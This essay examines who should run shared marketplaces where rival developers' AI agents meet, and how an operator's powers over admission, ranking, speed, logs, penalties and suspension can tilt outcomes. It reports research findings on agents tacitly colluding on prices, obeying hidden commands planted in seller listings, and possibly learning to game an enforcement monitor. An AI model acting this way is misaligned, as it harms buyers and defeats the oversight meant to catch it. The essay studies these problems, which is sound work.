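# Who should run the shared venues where rival developers' AI systems meet?

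## What is a neutral venue for AI systems, and why would anyone need one?

AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions for someone, such as sending messages, booking travel or buying goods. When both parties to a deal use agents, the agents need somewhere to meet, and that place often belongs to neither side. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, describes a hypothetical case. A company sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware, with permission to spend up to $20,000. Each supplier there has an agent that can negotiate and close deals. Maintenance problems stretch the bargaining over a few days, during which someone at the buying company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent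 checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

The mistake was the buyer's own, but the buyer can adopt only some of the remedies alone. It can make its agent ask for confirmation before committing. A cooling-off period has to bind the supplier too, so only the marketplace can impose one. Suppose the buyer's agent runs on one AI company's model, the supplier's agent runs on a competitor's, and a third company owns the marketplace. The third company chose the dispute process and decided which supplier's agent the buyer's agent met first. If it also sells its own model, or holds shares in one of the two AI companies, the losing side will wonder whether the ruling was fair.

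Deals with an agent on both sides are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2026, agents from the firm Pactum were negotiating with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but people negotiated for the suppliers. *Agents* (Choudary, 2026) describes two new consumer products, Muse and Instinct, that search for and evaluate offers for a shopper and should eventually buy. Choudary also sees potential for such agents to deal directly with agents across the market. The question of who should run the venues is therefore coming up while many of them are small or do not exist yet.

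An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. In the server case, the buyer and the supplier are principals; the two AI companies are developers and may never learn of the deal. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) treats such a sale as the product of two algorithms working under limits set by different principals, such as a seller's restriction on discounts or a buyer's cap on spending. A venue is a shared environment with common rules in which agents from different developers deal with, argue with or check one another. Examples include marketplaces, testing arenas and agent social networks such as Moltbook. The operator runs the venue and enforces its rules, whether or not it also writes them. A protocol is a published format that lets independently written programs exchange messages.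 A registry is a directory in which software can look up agents or tools and learn how to reach them.

Common rules distinguish a venue from other ways AI agents meet. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, want to study large populations of agents as societies, and they list what a host platform's rules have to settle: which actions the platform permits, what information participants see, how it resolves conflicts and what happens after a violation. Agents that meet through improvised channels on the open internet have no such common rules, however often they meet.

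### The layers of a venue

Different companies can run different parts of a venue, so it helps to take one apart.

| Layer | What it settles in the server purchase |
|---|---|
| Message format | How the buyer's agent asks for a quote and recognises the reply |
| Identity and directory | Which sellers' agents the buyer's agent can find, and which company answers for each |
| Marketplace or arena | Who may trade, whose offer comes first, how long an offer binds |
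| Judging and settlement | Who decides the dispute, and how money and goods move or go back |

All four layers lie outside the agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this to road safety, where driver training improves the driver and traffic lights shape what happens between drivers. A developer can do the equivalent of driver training. According to Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, before Anthropic sent its agents to haggle over things like second-hand bicycles, it consulted law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side. That may produce a better-mannered agent, but it gives a supplier no assurance about other developers' agents and nobody to complain to.

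Chan and colleagues sort the outside systems by function. Some attribute an agent's actions to a person or company, some shape the interaction (for instance by making promises between agents enforceable), and some respond to harm by taking incident reports or undoing what an agent did. Attribution already requires some kind of operator, because someone has to verify the legal identity of the person or company and link it to the agent, much as a registry office links a car to a driver. The name need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when a counterparty needs redress, which raises the question of whom rival developers would trust with the names.

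### What MCP and A2A do, and what they leave undone

Two protocols make up much of the message layer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server offers functions the agent can call and data it can read, and client software on the agent's side sends the requests. In the version of 28 July 2026, every request includes the protocol version, the client's name and capabilities, the tool to call and its arguments, so any copy of the server can answer without an opening handshake or a stored session. If a tool needs the user's confirmation partway through, the server replies that input is required and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's release post, Model Context Protocol (2026).

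Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the four objects the protocol defines. An Agent Card is a file that gives an agent's name, skills, address and required login method. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a current state. The two agents exchange Messages, and an Artifact is whatever the task produces. In the server purchase, the buyer's agent would fetch the seller's card and send a message asking for a quote. The seller's side would open a task, which might move from "submitted" to "working", pause at "input required" while the seller's agent waits for a delivery address, and end at "completed" with the quote as its artifact.

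A2A is designed for agents that are opaque to each other. The buyer's agent sees a card, a task number and a series of states, but not the seller's model, memory, tools or plan. This suits competitors, since neither has to expose its system. But the buyer's agent also cannot inspect the seller's agent for honesty or competence, so it has to rely on something outside the exchange.

The two protocols work together. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the example of a shop whose inventory agent reads stock levels through MCP and alerts an order agent, which then contacts suppliers' agents through A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, has housed both protocols since 17 August 2026.

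Neither protocol on its own lets an agent find another agent it doesn't already know about. An A2A client must already know the other agent's domain, because it fetches the card from a fixed path there, and MCP's base protocol has no way to discover servers. Jimenez, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed some fifteen schemes for filling this gap in *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms*, a working draft that engineers at Ericsson submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. They found no interoperable way for directories from different makers to exchange entries. MCP has a separate central registry, which checks that a publisher controls the name it registers. According to the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, registration is outside the A2A protocol, and a registry may return different cards, or more or less detail, depending on who asks. This is useful when a partner needs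 to see more than the public does, but it would also let a registry's operator hide a rival's agent.

There is a similar gap in trust. Jimenez and colleagues point out that a website certificate proves control of a domain but nothing about the agent behind it. The agent's card is its own advertisement. Ghumare remarks that the examples in the card's list of skills are closer to product copy than to documentation, and other agents read that list when they decide where to send work.

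The server purchase went wrong over authority. A2A has a task state for "authorisation required", but the current draft, as quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), leaves the scope, validity and revocation of any resulting permission to the agent's implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension. Two agents could follow the protocol and still close a deal using a permission that one principal had withdrawn the day before.

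*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) checked five agent protocols for six things that a self-governing group needs: admission and removal of members, structured argument, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human, and a tamper-evident log. Each was worth up to two points, and MCP and A2A each scored one out of twelve. MCP earned its point for partial auditability, which relied partly on sessions that the July 2026 version has since dropped. None of the five protocols had voting, recorded dissent or escalation. A2A's extension mechanism could in principle support all six, but the researchers found that nobody had used it for any of them.

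The score overstates the problem. The six criteria suit a committee of agents that must reach a joint decision, but a hardware marketplace has little use for a vote among sellers' agents. A message format can also work without admission rules, as e-mail does. But every marketplace needs a way to admit and remove participants and a reliable log, and if the protocol doesn't provide these, someone must add them on top of it.

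### Three tiers of governance

How much a venue's operator can do depends on what the agents' owners have in common. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two agents in an interaction. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, can change or stop any of them, and trusts them because it knows where they came from. Under federated governance, several organisations enter a shared environment on agreed terms, each controls only its own agents, and a framework mediates trust between them. Open environments have no central authority, so an agent must verify its counterpart or treat it as hostile, and any shared minimum rules come from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

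The venues discussed here belong mostly to the federated tier, which covers very different arrangements. The participants may write the framework together, or a single mediating party may set the terms. The participants' interests may coincide or conflict. Reid and colleagues classify fraud detection among banks as cooperative and participant-run, and cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks pooled fraud patterns without pooling customer data. Online marketplaces are the opposite case, with conflicting interests and one mediating party. On Amazon, retailers' automated pricing systems already compete under rules the company sets.

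The shared framework has two layers. The agreement layer binds the organisations. It sets standards of conduct, defines terms like "delivery" or "authorise payment", names the arbitrators, specifies the evidence they will accept and sets the cancellation period. The infrastructure layer is the technical system in which the agents act. It includes enforced message formats, shared logs, reputation records and circuit breakers that pause trading.

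Price collusion shows why a venue needs both an agreement and infrastructure. Several sellers' agents, each told only to maximise its own margin, may learn from watching one another that undercutting is unprofitable, and settle on high prices without communicating. The sellers profit, so they have little reason to look for the problem. The agreement has to require them to monitor their agents and report, and the infrastructure has to check for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. A ban without monitoring would catch almost nobody. Different bodies could be responsible for the two layers. For example, an association of sellers could write the agreement while a company runs the infrastructure.

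Reid and colleagues' scheme sets market failures aside and treats a platform that introduces its own agents as simply another participant. That simplification is reasonable for a study of how agents malfunction together, but it removes the neutrality problem by definition. A seller that also ranks the offers and hears the complaints is in a different position from the other sellers.

### Why companies do not simply make arrangements in pairs

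Two companies whose agents deal with each other regularly can sign a contract and test their systems together without a venue operator. This gets harder with more companies, because n companies form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and each pair needs its own arrangement. Ten companies make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The hundred-and-first company would need a hundred new arrangements, but only one if the companies shared a common venue.

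The formula gives an upper limit. If fifty buyers deal only with fifty sellers, there are 2,500 possible pairs, and many of those will never trade. A shared protocol also removes some of the work, since no pair has to invent its own message format, but the expensive part remains. Reid and colleagues note that two companies can use the same field, such as "deadline" or "authorised", to mean different things, and their agents will carry on without noticing. When something goes wrong, each company has only its own records, and the two sets may not link up. No company can build an accurate copy of the others' agents to test against.

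Some safeguards work for a company acting alone. Chan and colleagues point out that an oversight layer that lets a user interrupt an agent, or a system for undoing its actions, is useful immediately, whereas a communication protocol or an agent ID is useful only if the other side recognises it. Verification falls between the two. In Xie's theoretical model, a seller may pay for too little verification of its own agent because part of the benefit goes to buyers, who save the cost of checking. The seller may also pay for too much when verification mainly helps it charge a higher price. A venue that sets one verification standard for everyone could in principle correct either error.

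The saving also gives the operator leverage over participants. In a hundred-member venue, a participant that falls out with the operator would have to negotiate separately with up to 99 others to keep its trading partners.

### Sandbox economies and permeability

What happens in a venue may also affect people who never enter it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It describes these economies by their origin and permeability. Origin is whether people design the economy deliberately or it emerges as a by-product of adoption. Permeability is how much events inside it affect the human economy outside, and vice versa.

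Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a holiday booking. Two travellers' agents want the same room for the same date and bid for it through a third agent. One traveller cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. The first traveller's agent gives way, receives compensation in a virtual currency, and spends it later on a request that matters more to its user. If the currency collapses, the damage is limited to some people's holidays when it buys only concessions inside the system, but people can lose money when it is freely exchangeable. A completely sealed system would be useless because the agents have to book a real room. In an unplanned and fully permeable system, AI agents would simply take part in the existing economy, which is roughly where Tomašev and colleagues think the current path leads.

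Their warning case is the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall that briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices. The trading programs of 2010 were much simpler than today's agents and worked in one unusually fast market, so the crash shows that such cascades can happen but is weak evidence of how likely they are among purchasing agents. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical consumer example in which an energy retailer cuts its price slightly, many consumers' agents switch to it at once, the retailer raises its price to cope, and the agents all leave again.

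An operator can dampen this with waiting periods, limits on exchange or trading halts like those stock exchanges impose when prices fall too fast. But no single actor controls permeability, and an operator that slows its venue for safety may lose traffic to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat permeability as a collective action problem.

### Three senses of neutrality

A venue is neutral if neither its rules nor the way they are applied favours any participant because of who built or owns that participant. People use "neutral" in at least three senses, and an operator can satisfy one while failing another.

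Equal rules means that the same written conditions apply to everyone. This is the easiest sense to check, because anyone can read the rules, but also the easiest to satisfy in form only. A marketplace could require every agent to hold a safety certificate that only one developer's models have. Identical rules can also cause problems that nobody intended. In Xie's model, two agents that follow the same fairness rule can fail to trade because they estimate the value of the goods differently. Suppose a server costs the supplier $10,000 and both agents must split the gain from the sale equally. The seller's agent estimates that the server is worth $18,000 to the buyer, so it holds out for $14,000. The buyer's agent estimates that it is worth $14,000, so it will pay no more than $12,000. The sale fails even though both estimates leave a profit to share.

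Equal treatment depends on how the operator applies the rules. Two agents may face the same listing policy while one gets faster connections, a higher ranking or a quicker hearing for its complaints. Outsiders can rarely see this because the only evidence, if any exists, is in the operator's logs.

An operator has no stake in the result if it gains nothing extra when a particular participant wins. Almost every operator has some interests. One that earns commission wants deals to close, so it may dislike cooling-off periods, but it has no reason to care whose model closes the deals. An operator that is also a developer has a reason to favor its own model.

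None of the three guarantees equal outcomes. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each offered a book and sent an agent running on a Claude model to trade it on a common floor. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Anthropic supplied both the agents and the floor, so the experiment involved no rival developers. If the finding also holds among rival developers' agents, customers of the stronger model would get better deals even on a fair floor. An unfair floor would also be hard to detect from results alone, because an operator's agents could win more often than a competitor's through either a better model or a ranking tilted in their favor. This is the main reason to consider the operator's stake separately from its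 conduct, since outsiders can usually find out who owns a venue but often can't find out how it is run.

A venue can also gradually lose its neutrality through capture, in which a body meant to serve all participants comes to serve a few of them. This can happen, for instance, when the largest developers supply the engineers who draft the certificate. An operator has legitimacy when the people bound by its rules have good reason to accept them even though they did not write them. An operator could have equal rules, treat everyone alike and own no share in any developer, but still lack legitimacy if it rewrote the cancellation policy overnight and the company with the unwanted servers had no way to object.

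## What does an operator decide, and how can each decision tilt the outcome?

Before the buyer's agent in the server example reads an offer, the marketplace's operator has decided which suppliers may take part, in what order their offers appear, how fast their agents may send messages and what each side can see of the other. After the sale, the operator keeps the logs, watches for misconduct and punishes it, sets the rules for disputes, and can suspend a participant. An honest operator needs all eight powers, but an operator can also use each of them to favour one participant over another. Some kinds of favouritism are much easier to spot than others.

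### Admission and identity

Admission checks keep out fraudulent sellers and make sure a real company answers for each agent. An operator can abuse these checks by demanding a certificate that only one developer can get, or just by processing applications slowly. A supplier whose application waits three months loses three months of sales and reviews.

It is unclear how much a late start hurts an AI system. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who chose among AI systems to answer factual questions and gradually came to prefer the systems that answered correctly. Six systems competed for 100 steps, and then a seventh joined. When DeepSeek V3.2 joined a market where one system already had more than half the traffic, it got 12% of the queries, against the 13% implied by its benchmark score. Qwen3, the best system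 on the benchmark, joined a less concentrated market and got 36%, more than the 29% implied by its score. So delay did little harm in this test, but the simulated users could freely try another system at any step, which companies with supply contracts can't do.

An outsider cannot detect unfair admission from sales figures, because rejected companies never appear in them. They would need the dates, decisions and reasons for all applications. Without these records, a tester could submit near-identical agents under different company names and compare the waiting times.

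### Ranking and the order of offers

A marketplace with thousands of listings has to put some of them first, and buyers gain a lot from a good ranking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Microsoft, simulates a market where this gain can be measured. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for particular dishes and amenities, and agents for 300 Mexican restaurants answered them. A parallel version used contractors instead of restaurants. A central server let the agents search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. Each customer's score was the value of a fully met request minus the price, and an order that lacked a required dish or amenity had no value. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several smaller open models. Each experiment had five runs.

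When the server gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with ordinary text search, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. Going from 3 results to 100 cut the customers' total score by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. An operator therefore affects the outcome even if it shows everything and leaves the choice to the agents.

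But whoever ranks the offers also influences which ones sell, as airlines that owned travel agents' booking screens knew. Suppose buyers' agents see two offers, one from the operator's own agent and one from a rival that is $10 better. They take the first offer 70% of the time and the better offer the other 30%. If the order is random, the operator's offer comes first in 50 of 100 sales and wins 35 of them. It wins none of the other 50, because the rival's offer is then both first and better. If the operator always puts its own offer first, it wins 70 of the 100 sales.

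| Order of the two offers | Sales won by the operator's agent, out of 100 | Buyers' loss compared with always getting the better offer |
|---|---|---|
| Better offer first | 0 | $0 |
| Random | 35 | $350 |
| Operator's offer first | 70 | $700 |

Compared with random order, favouring itself gains the operator 35 sales and costs buyers an extra $350. Random order treats the two sellers alike, but it costs buyers $350 more than ranking by quality would. Avoiding that extra cost is an honest reason to refuse randomisation, but a dishonest operator can give the same reason.

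The 70% is invented, and how much a listing gains from its position varies widely between real agents, depending on the model. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses, the strongest models chose each position about equally often, while the small Qwen3-4B chose the third-listed restaurant 57% of the time and the third-listed contractor 67% of the time. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, presenting each choice in both orders. Five small open models took the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 weighed price and quality and were less influenced by position. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between software tools with identical listings. First place raised a tool's share by about 72 percentage points, though Claude favoured second place.

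Those tests used short lists. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), the closest later test with newer models, used nine simulated shopping sites. Its team includes two of the Magentic researchers. They ran every purchase in two versions with the same request, products and prices, one plain and one with eight common steering devices, such as sponsored slots, biased ranking and late fees. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 79% of the plain runs and 17% of the steered ones. The most robust, GPT-5.6 Sol on low reasoning effort, fell from 91% to 54%. On the general-retail site, where that model had a perfect score without steering, sponsored placement alone cut its success to 63% and biased ranking alone cut it to 75%.

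More reasoning helped on ordinary catalogues. With all eight devices on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 52% of the time at low effort and 90% at high effort. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, the high-effort version succeeded in 90% of plain runs and none of the 50 steered ones. In every steered run, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable product. A routine that made the agent establish the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before paying raised success in the steered runs to 80%. Buyers can therefore partly protect themselves, although a smaller open model reached only 4% with the same routine on the standard tasks. The steered shops always favoured products other than the best one, so the results measure the damage when a shop's interests conflict with the buyer's, but not how often that happens.

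The paired design would also work as an audit, because running the same request with and without the operator's adjustments shows what they do. On a live venue only the operator can switch them off, so an outsider has to work from records, and a mild bias takes many sales to detect. If the operator in the example put its own offer first 60% of the time instead of always, it would win 42 sales in 100 rather than the fair 35. An auditor who knew the fair figure would need about 370 sales for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a record of which offer appeared first, about 190 would be enough. In practice the auditor would rarely know the fair figure, since it depends on how the buyers' agents choose and which offer was better.

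An operator can compete in its own market without harming it. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses a platform where AI models bid to answer users' queries and the operator enters its own model. If the operator publicly announces what its model is worth for each query and bids exactly that amount, its bid acts as a minimum price, and the value the market produces cannot fall below that amount. This result depends on the operator being honest about the value. If it exaggerated, it would win queries it should lose, and the high bid would cost it little because it would be paying itself.

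### Speed and rate limits

Rate limits stop one participant from flooding the others with messages, but in the Magentic experiments a delay of even a second or two could have decided most sales. When several businesses sent proposals, the customers' agents accepted the first to arrive in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions, so they never waited to compare proposals there. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though the gap was smaller in their mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13%.

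An operator could exploit this without changing the ranking. It could run its own agent on the same servers as the marketplace, allow it more requests per minute, or hold rivals' messages a little longer for security checks. A supplier can measure how long its messages take to reach the operator, but not how long the operator holds them. To detect these practices, an outsider would need records of when each message arrived and when the operator passed it on, or test accounts that send identical offers at the same moment under different names.

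The operator could also remove the reward for speed by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office market run by AI agents, software similarly picked agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The one-minute delay would slow urgent purchases, but a company buying servers can wait.

### What each side can see

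A venue has to hide some information, such as a buyer's spending limit. If suppliers' agents can see that the buyer may spend up to $20,000, their offers will drift towards that amount. The operator also has to decide what sellers may show a buyer's agent, because some agents accept claims without checking them.

Bansal and colleagues let businesses add five kinds of dishonest text to their descriptions: invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, and weaker and stronger versions of a hidden command telling the customer's agent what to buy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and the hidden commands often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business. *Advertising to Agents* found that milder language also works. Repeated praise that made no checkable claim raised a tool's share of choices by about 43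 percentage points, and warning the agent about it helped only one model in five. The paper recommends that registries list capabilities and limits in structured fields and keep sales text away from the agent while it chooses. An operator could apply that advice strictly to rivals but make exceptions for a partner.

An operator's ranking may affect how much harm the sellers' text does. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error what earned them most. The platform chose how much to rank by quality or by payment, and the sellers chose how aggressively to write their descriptions. When only the platform learned, consumers' gains from trade fell by 27% because it learned to sell the top places. When only the sellers learned and the platform ranked by quality, those gains rose by 10% because the better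 sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions. When both learned, the gains fell by 37%. The simulated buyer was a formula with a built-in preference for top places, calibrated to earlier tests of language models. The harm disappeared without the buyer's biases, so the percentages depend on the accuracy of that calibration.

The timing of information also matters. In one test by Li and colleagues, the full price of a product appeared only on its own page, not in the search results. GPT-5.6 Terra bought that product in 35 of 60 attempts, although a better one was available.

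The operator usually sees more than either side. Kireyev found that, given identical choices, GPT-5.4 booked hotels at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. An operator that knows which model each buyer's agent runs on, perhaps from its admission forms, could show more expensive rooms to the agents that tend to book them. An outsider could detect this only with exact copies of the replies two different agents received to the same request at the same time.

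### Access to logs

Most of these checks depend on the operator's logs. An operator has good reason to restrict access to them, since they contain buyers' budgets and suppliers' bids. But if the operator also sells, its own agent could learn from every rival's bid while each rival sees only its own. The way to detect this is to have someone other than the operator keep a separate log of who reads the operator's logs.

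Complaints are a poor substitute for logs because people may not notice that they are losing. For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents traded real belongings on Slack, with a budget of $100 each, without consulting them. Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its 186 deals totaled just over $4,000.

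For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, to the same buyer. Yet on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. They gave these answers after seeing their results from all four markets.

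The participants were colleagues trading small things for fun, and people who negotiate for a living would probably look more closely. The gap came from the models rather than the venue, but a biased venue would look much the same to the losing side.

Outside auditors have trouble too. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites evidence that Amazon's recommendations favoured the company's own products over comparable ones from other sellers, and notes that audits of such systems are limited when the platform decides which experiments outsiders may run. Research simulations can offer fuller access. *Toolflation* (2026), a study of seller agents in a simulated market for software tools, published every description, selection, seller's turn and judge's decision, so others can check its results without rerunning a model. A commercial venue could not publish all this, but it could give it to an auditor under a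 confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then report the size of a bias in money, as *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) does for marketing cues by measuring how much extra a product can cost before the cue stops making up for it.

### Surveillance and penalties

An experiment supports Reid and colleagues' concern about price collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices against each other over many periods. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit charged about 22% more than the competitive price. This is tacit collusion, in which each agent avoids undercutting the other because it expects retaliation.

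The effect was fragile. It fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. With three sellers, prices were 36% above the competitive level, compared with 11% with four and only 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Before it punishes anyone, the operator already controls the number of sellers and what they see of each other's prices. The data result is a problem for a neutral operator, though, because prices stayed high when both sellers had the same full price history and fell when one of them had less.

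An operator must decide whether to enforce a rule against collusion or only state it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and enforced rules in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Two firms each sold two products, and collusion meant dividing the market, with each firm specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules.

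The first condition had no rules. In the second, the agents' instructions included a ban on collusion. In the third, a program checked the public quantities and market shares for signs of coordination, and a second program applied a published scale of increasing penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit (at least $200), then a suspension. Firms could earn back good standing, and every step was recorded in a log that the program could add to but not alter.

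Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforcement. Enforcement reduced the average level of collusion in all six pairings. The programs issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

The size of this effect may be overstated, because the enforcement program looked for high concentration and specialisation, and the researchers measured collusion by the same two things. The agents may have learned to keep those figures low rather than to compete. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that firms could game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms, no contracts and no new entrants is a narrow test.

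The evidence on written bans is also mixed. In the Cournot study, GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Keppo and colleagues report that the same model responded to instructions to avoid collusion when it was setting prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that warning DeepSeek-V3.1 agents lowered prices but did not remove the overcharge. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that priced at random lowered them further. The three experiments used different markets and wordings, so it's hard to say when a ban will work, but penalties worked in both studies that tried them.

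An operator that sets the penalties can also decide which firms they deter. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition for deterrence as *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of that penalty to the firm, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra $1,000 and the penalty is $5,000, a 20% chance of being penalised is just enough to deter it. If the operator checks a favoured firm half as often, the expected penalty falls to $500 and collusion becomes profitable, even though the published rules and fines are the same for everyone.

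A list of penalties will not reveal this, since it contains only the cases the operator pursued. An outsider needs the raw market data and the exact detection rules to rerun them on everyone and look for unpunished violations. The published rules and permanent log in the Cournot study would allow that. Reading the agents' written reasoning would be less reliable. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers, and found that the model whose reasoning was structurally most faithful to its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

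### Dispute rules

An operator can punish cheating after a trade or make cheating impossible during it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several ways of doing each. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made, and a unit was worth 3 points to an agent that needed it. The agents bartered, and any agent could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, 16 programmed cheats joined in three waves. Ng and Shen ran the market with messages alone and then with each of seven mechanisms added.

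| Mechanism | How it works | Average points per honest agent over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides agree, a neutral program carries out the trade and neither can cheat | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents drop partners who cheat and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions, adapted from the Cournot study | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No formal mechanism | 1,209 |
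| Contracting | Signed contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | A public trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Judicial | Victims pay a fee to file a complaint | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents spend their own points to punish others | 685 |

Mediation was free, and agents used it for 58% of trades. Contracts did badly because many agents refused to sign them or let them expire, and agents breached about a fifth of those that came due. The researchers then attacked the mediated market with cheating agents that ran on a language model and had increasingly refined instructions. The most effective version spread rumours nobody could disprove about real trades and flooded honest agents with bait offers. This reduced the honest agents' points by 13%, but the market kept working.

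Each figure comes from a single run with one model. The first version of the attack *raised* honest agents' points by 14%, which suggests that differences of this size may be due to chance. I would not read much into the order of the middle rows, but the gap between mediation and the two lowest rows is large enough to take seriously.

In the complaint system, a small bias can deter victims from filing. A victim gained 2 points if a complaint succeeded (3 in compensation minus a 1-point filing fee) and lost 3 if it was rejected as false or invalid (the fee plus a 2-point penalty). Filing was therefore worthwhile only with at least a 60% chance of success. An operator that let a favoured company win a few more of the borderline cases could push complainants' chances against it below 60%. Complaints against that company would then stop, and its record would look clean.

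An outsider would need the full case files to find such a bias, including the evidence each side could obtain from the operator's logs. A second judge could decide the same cases with the names removed, and comparing the two sets of decisions would show whether names had mattered. Someone must also choose the judges. This problem didn't arise in the simulation, because the mediator was part of the simulator's code and had no stake in any trade. The study supports having a trustworthy mediator but can't show how rival companies would find one.

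### Suspension

Suspension stops harm quickly, for instance when a supplier's agent is taking payments and delivering nothing. It is also the most direct way to help a competitor. In the Cournot study, a suspended firm produced nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds, which left the market to its only rival. The program suspended firms 12 times and turned down 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

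A human operator has more discretion. It can suspend a rival before investigating but give a partner a week to explain itself, or it can time a suspension to fall just before a large order. Suspending one supplier moves its sales to the others, whereas halting the whole venue in an emergency affects everyone. An outsider checking for bias would need to know when each suspension began, what evidence the operator had at that moment, and which similar cases did not lead to one. Even a quick and fair appeal only restores an innocent supplier's account, while its competitor keeps the orders.

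## What happens when a company owns the venue?

A company that owns a marketplace for agents usually holds all the powers just described. Most venues today have such an owner, for good reasons.

### The case for a private owner

A single company can open a venue sooner than a committee that must first agree on its own members. It can also cover the startup costs. A new marketplace needs servers, fraud checks and support staff before it earns any commission, and an owner that expects profits later has a reason to pay for them. An association would have to collect the money from members who don't yet know whether they will use the venue. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first where people already hire human agents, or where large platforms emerged to match strangers with each other. Their examples of such platforms are LinkedIn,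 Upwork, Zillow and Airbnb, all built by private companies.

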